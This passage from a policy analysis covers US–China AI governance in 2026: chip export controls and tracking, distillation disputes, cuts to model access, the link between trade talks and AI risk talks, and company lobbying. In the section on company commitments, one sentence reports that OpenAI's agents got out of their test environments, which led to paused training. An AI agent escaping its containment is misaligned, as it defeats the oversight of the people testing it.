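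This dispute matters for AI risks because chips would also be the easiest thing for inspectors to count. Enforcing the rule has already shown how much governments depend on companies for information. CBS News reported that one of Nvidia's "preferred" partners, a subsidiary of a Chinese company, agreed to lease 300 servers containing the latest chips to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use its software to confirm where their chips are, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, and Commerce Department auditors can use the results.

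An international agreement would need similar chip tracking. But China now knows chip tracking mainly as a way for the United States to keep chips from it, and would hardly trust software that Nvidia wrote. The restrictions may also push Chinese companies towards Huawei chips, which only China could count reliably.

### Copied models and cancelled access

American companies also accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that groups based mostly in China were doing this on an "industrial scale" through tens of thousands of surrogate accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). American companies had recently begun telling each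 other about such attempts (Semafor, *US accuses China of AI theft*).

On 8 September the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not show how much China's AI industry overall relies on the practice. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that American developers use distillation too. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

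Kratsios and Anthropic also argue that copying is a safety risk, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but tighter control over access would protect American sales as well as the public.

The dispute could hinder joint testing because testers use a model in much the same way as companies that copy it. To learn whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, a tester sends it thousands of varied questions and would like to see how it reasons. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning. A Chinese institute that wanted to test the model thoroughly might need an exemption from a company that suspects Chinese laboratories of theft.

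In June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable and to the more capable Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public altogether. The government had lifted its controls on Fable by mid-July, but customers outside the United States, such as a hospital in France or a bank in India, now had reason to worry that Washington could cut off an American model at a few days' notice.

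Nobody can cut off a model that the customer has already downloaded, which helps China's open-weight developers win business abroad. Open release also suits companies that are short of chips, since customers run the models on their own machines. The November rule therefore gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to publish their weights and Beijing another reason to refuse limits on publishing them. Singh writes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that some developers already fear an American ban on their open models. Zhou noted that by mid-October the United States had not put any of these companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

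### AI talks beside tariff talks

The AI talks between the US and China came out of the same summits as their trade talks. In May and September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to communicate better about AI risks, and also agreed on new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and a longer trade truce, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

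The trade talks keep officials in regular contact. They also give each president something to announce at home, which an incident channel does not. A consultant quoted by Ng thinks starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could build trust.

The talks have so far survived each new dispute over technology.

| Dispute in 2026 | AI talks soon afterwards |
|---|---|
| 23 April: White House memo on copied models | Mid-May: Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue in Beijing |
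| 8 September: US agencies name six Chinese companies | 20 September: officials discuss AI in New York; by 25 September the presidents agree to an incident channel |
| 16 November: US rule on rented chips | 19 November: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

Three cases prove little, especially since the talks have not yet required either government to do anything difficult. China has broken off more substantial cooperation before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended talks with the United States on climate change and illegal drugs and cancelled several military meetings. Cooperation on drugs resumed in November 2023, when the United States took a Chinese police forensic institute off its trade blacklist. In effect, the United States loosened an export control in exchange for China's cooperation on a shared problem.

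Trade tensions could soon test the AI channel again. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). NDTV reported that the presidents left Shenzhen without announcing when the $30 billion of tariff cuts would start. If the truce collapses, suspending the AI channel would let Beijing show its anger at little loss to itself.

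Bessent's part in both sets of talks makes it harder to keep the two subjects separate. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department said it wrote the chip rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Politico reported that Bessent pushed it through. Bessent had promoted the AI dialogue in his New York speech six days before the rule came out.

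### Can export controls stay out of the risk talks?

MacCarthy and Schonander say the risk talks should exclude export controls, open-weight policy and Chinese access to American models. They rule out bargains such as better chips for China in return for limits on its open models, because they want the two governments to act in parallel, without concessions to each other. If Washington did make concessions, Beijing would have a reason to withhold cooperation until the next one, as it may have learned to do over drugs. Keeping chips out of the talks also protects them politically in Washington. Members of Congress who want tighter export controls can support an incident channel, but they would attack a deal that also gave China Nvidia's best processors.

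MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the separation has to work in both directions. If American officials used the risk talks to slow China's AI industry, they would be pursuing the aim of the export controls by other means.

Beijing has less reason to accept the separation. Its officials protested about American restrictions at the 2024 talks in Geneva, and its Commerce Ministry treats the chip rule as a breach of what the presidents agreed. Some measures also cannot be separated from chips. An agreement to limit training runs would have to limit, or at least count, the chips that developers use. China would be unlikely to accept a count that helped American officials find gaps in their export controls, and Washington would find it hard to promise not to use what it learned.

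Miller mentions analysts who thought that renting chips to China would give the United States leverage if Chinese companies came to depend on them. The November rule reduces some of that leverage, although Washington could use case-by-case licensing to offer access again as part of a bargain.

Negotiators can probably keep the two subjects separate when they discuss an incident channel, a format for test results or the screening of DNA orders, because none of these affects how much computing power anyone has, but they cannot do so when they discuss a slowdown. Those who want to discuss both kinds of measure would do better to start with the first three and avoid making them conditional on progress toward a slowdown.

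### When companies and governments disagree

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The Trump administration took the same view.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it and it does not limit the speed of development. China could not rely on a promise that an American company might drop next year. But if the auditors produce useful reports, the US government would have better information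 for any warning to Beijing.

Some evidence suggests that the companies mean what they say. OpenAI interrupted the training of its most capable models after its agents got out of their test environments, and reportedly shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Both decisions probably cost it money. But Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge in February and would no longer pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the game's terms, a company that stops alone gives its rivals the payoff T, so it asks for a rule that stops everyone.

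European companies have asked for less regulation, and they partly succeeded. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, urged the European Commission to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission could also cite delays in the technical standards that companies needed. The same law that gave manufacturers and banks more time also added the ban on AI tools for making intimate images without consent.

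Nvidia shows how quickly a company's position can change. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long lobbied against strict chip controls, arguing that they would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. He briefly lost his job in November over his ties to an executive at a customer under investigation for diverting chips to China. A week after his return, Nvidia said it would apply the new rule worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to write it into law, Hindustan Times reported. Political pressure explains the timing, but Nvidia could also afford the change. Its August forecast of $108 billion in revenue for the next quarter already assumed no data-centre sales in China, so it could rely on other customers, much as DuPont could rely on other products.

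Critics say companies back the rules that suit them, and this record mostly supports that claim. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic urged tighter export controls on China in July and said its Chinese competitors were catching up by copying models. Those controls would slow the competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. Nvidia opposed strict controls on its own products until Congress pressured it.

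A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits are helping the ozone layer recover. Governments can check how a rule would affect the company that proposed it and that company's smaller competitors. A test of whether AI models help users make biological weapons would apply to Anthropic's models as much as anyone's, and it need not burden small developers if it covers only the most capable models. If the rule also required a large permanent security staff, small developers might have to leave the market. Governments should therefore ask independent specialists to write the tests, and for an international rule some of those specialists would have to be Chinese. Otherwise Chinese officials could suspect that American proposals on AI serve American companies, as Europeans once suspected of American proposals on CFCs.

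### Where the pressure is greatest

Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions faces the least commercial pressure. Companies may sell software for early warning, but nobody makes much money from software that could order a launch. Limits on help with biological weapons would also cost companies fairly little, because few paying customers need to know how to spread a pathogen. Limits on hacking would cost much more, because they would also affect models that write and repair code, which earn companies a lot of money.

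Autonomous weapons fall in between. Arms companies have a growing stake in them, but their main customers are governments, which want the weapons for military reasons.

For loss of control, the commercial pressure against a limit depends on the remedy. Containing agents during tests adds to a company's costs without stopping its sales, whereas slowing development would threaten the return on hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Broad rules against harms to citizens also face commercial pressure, because the harmful feature is often part of what the company sells. Even the November chip rule, which Washington justified on national-security grounds, exempts certain recommendation systems used by online shops and social media, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.
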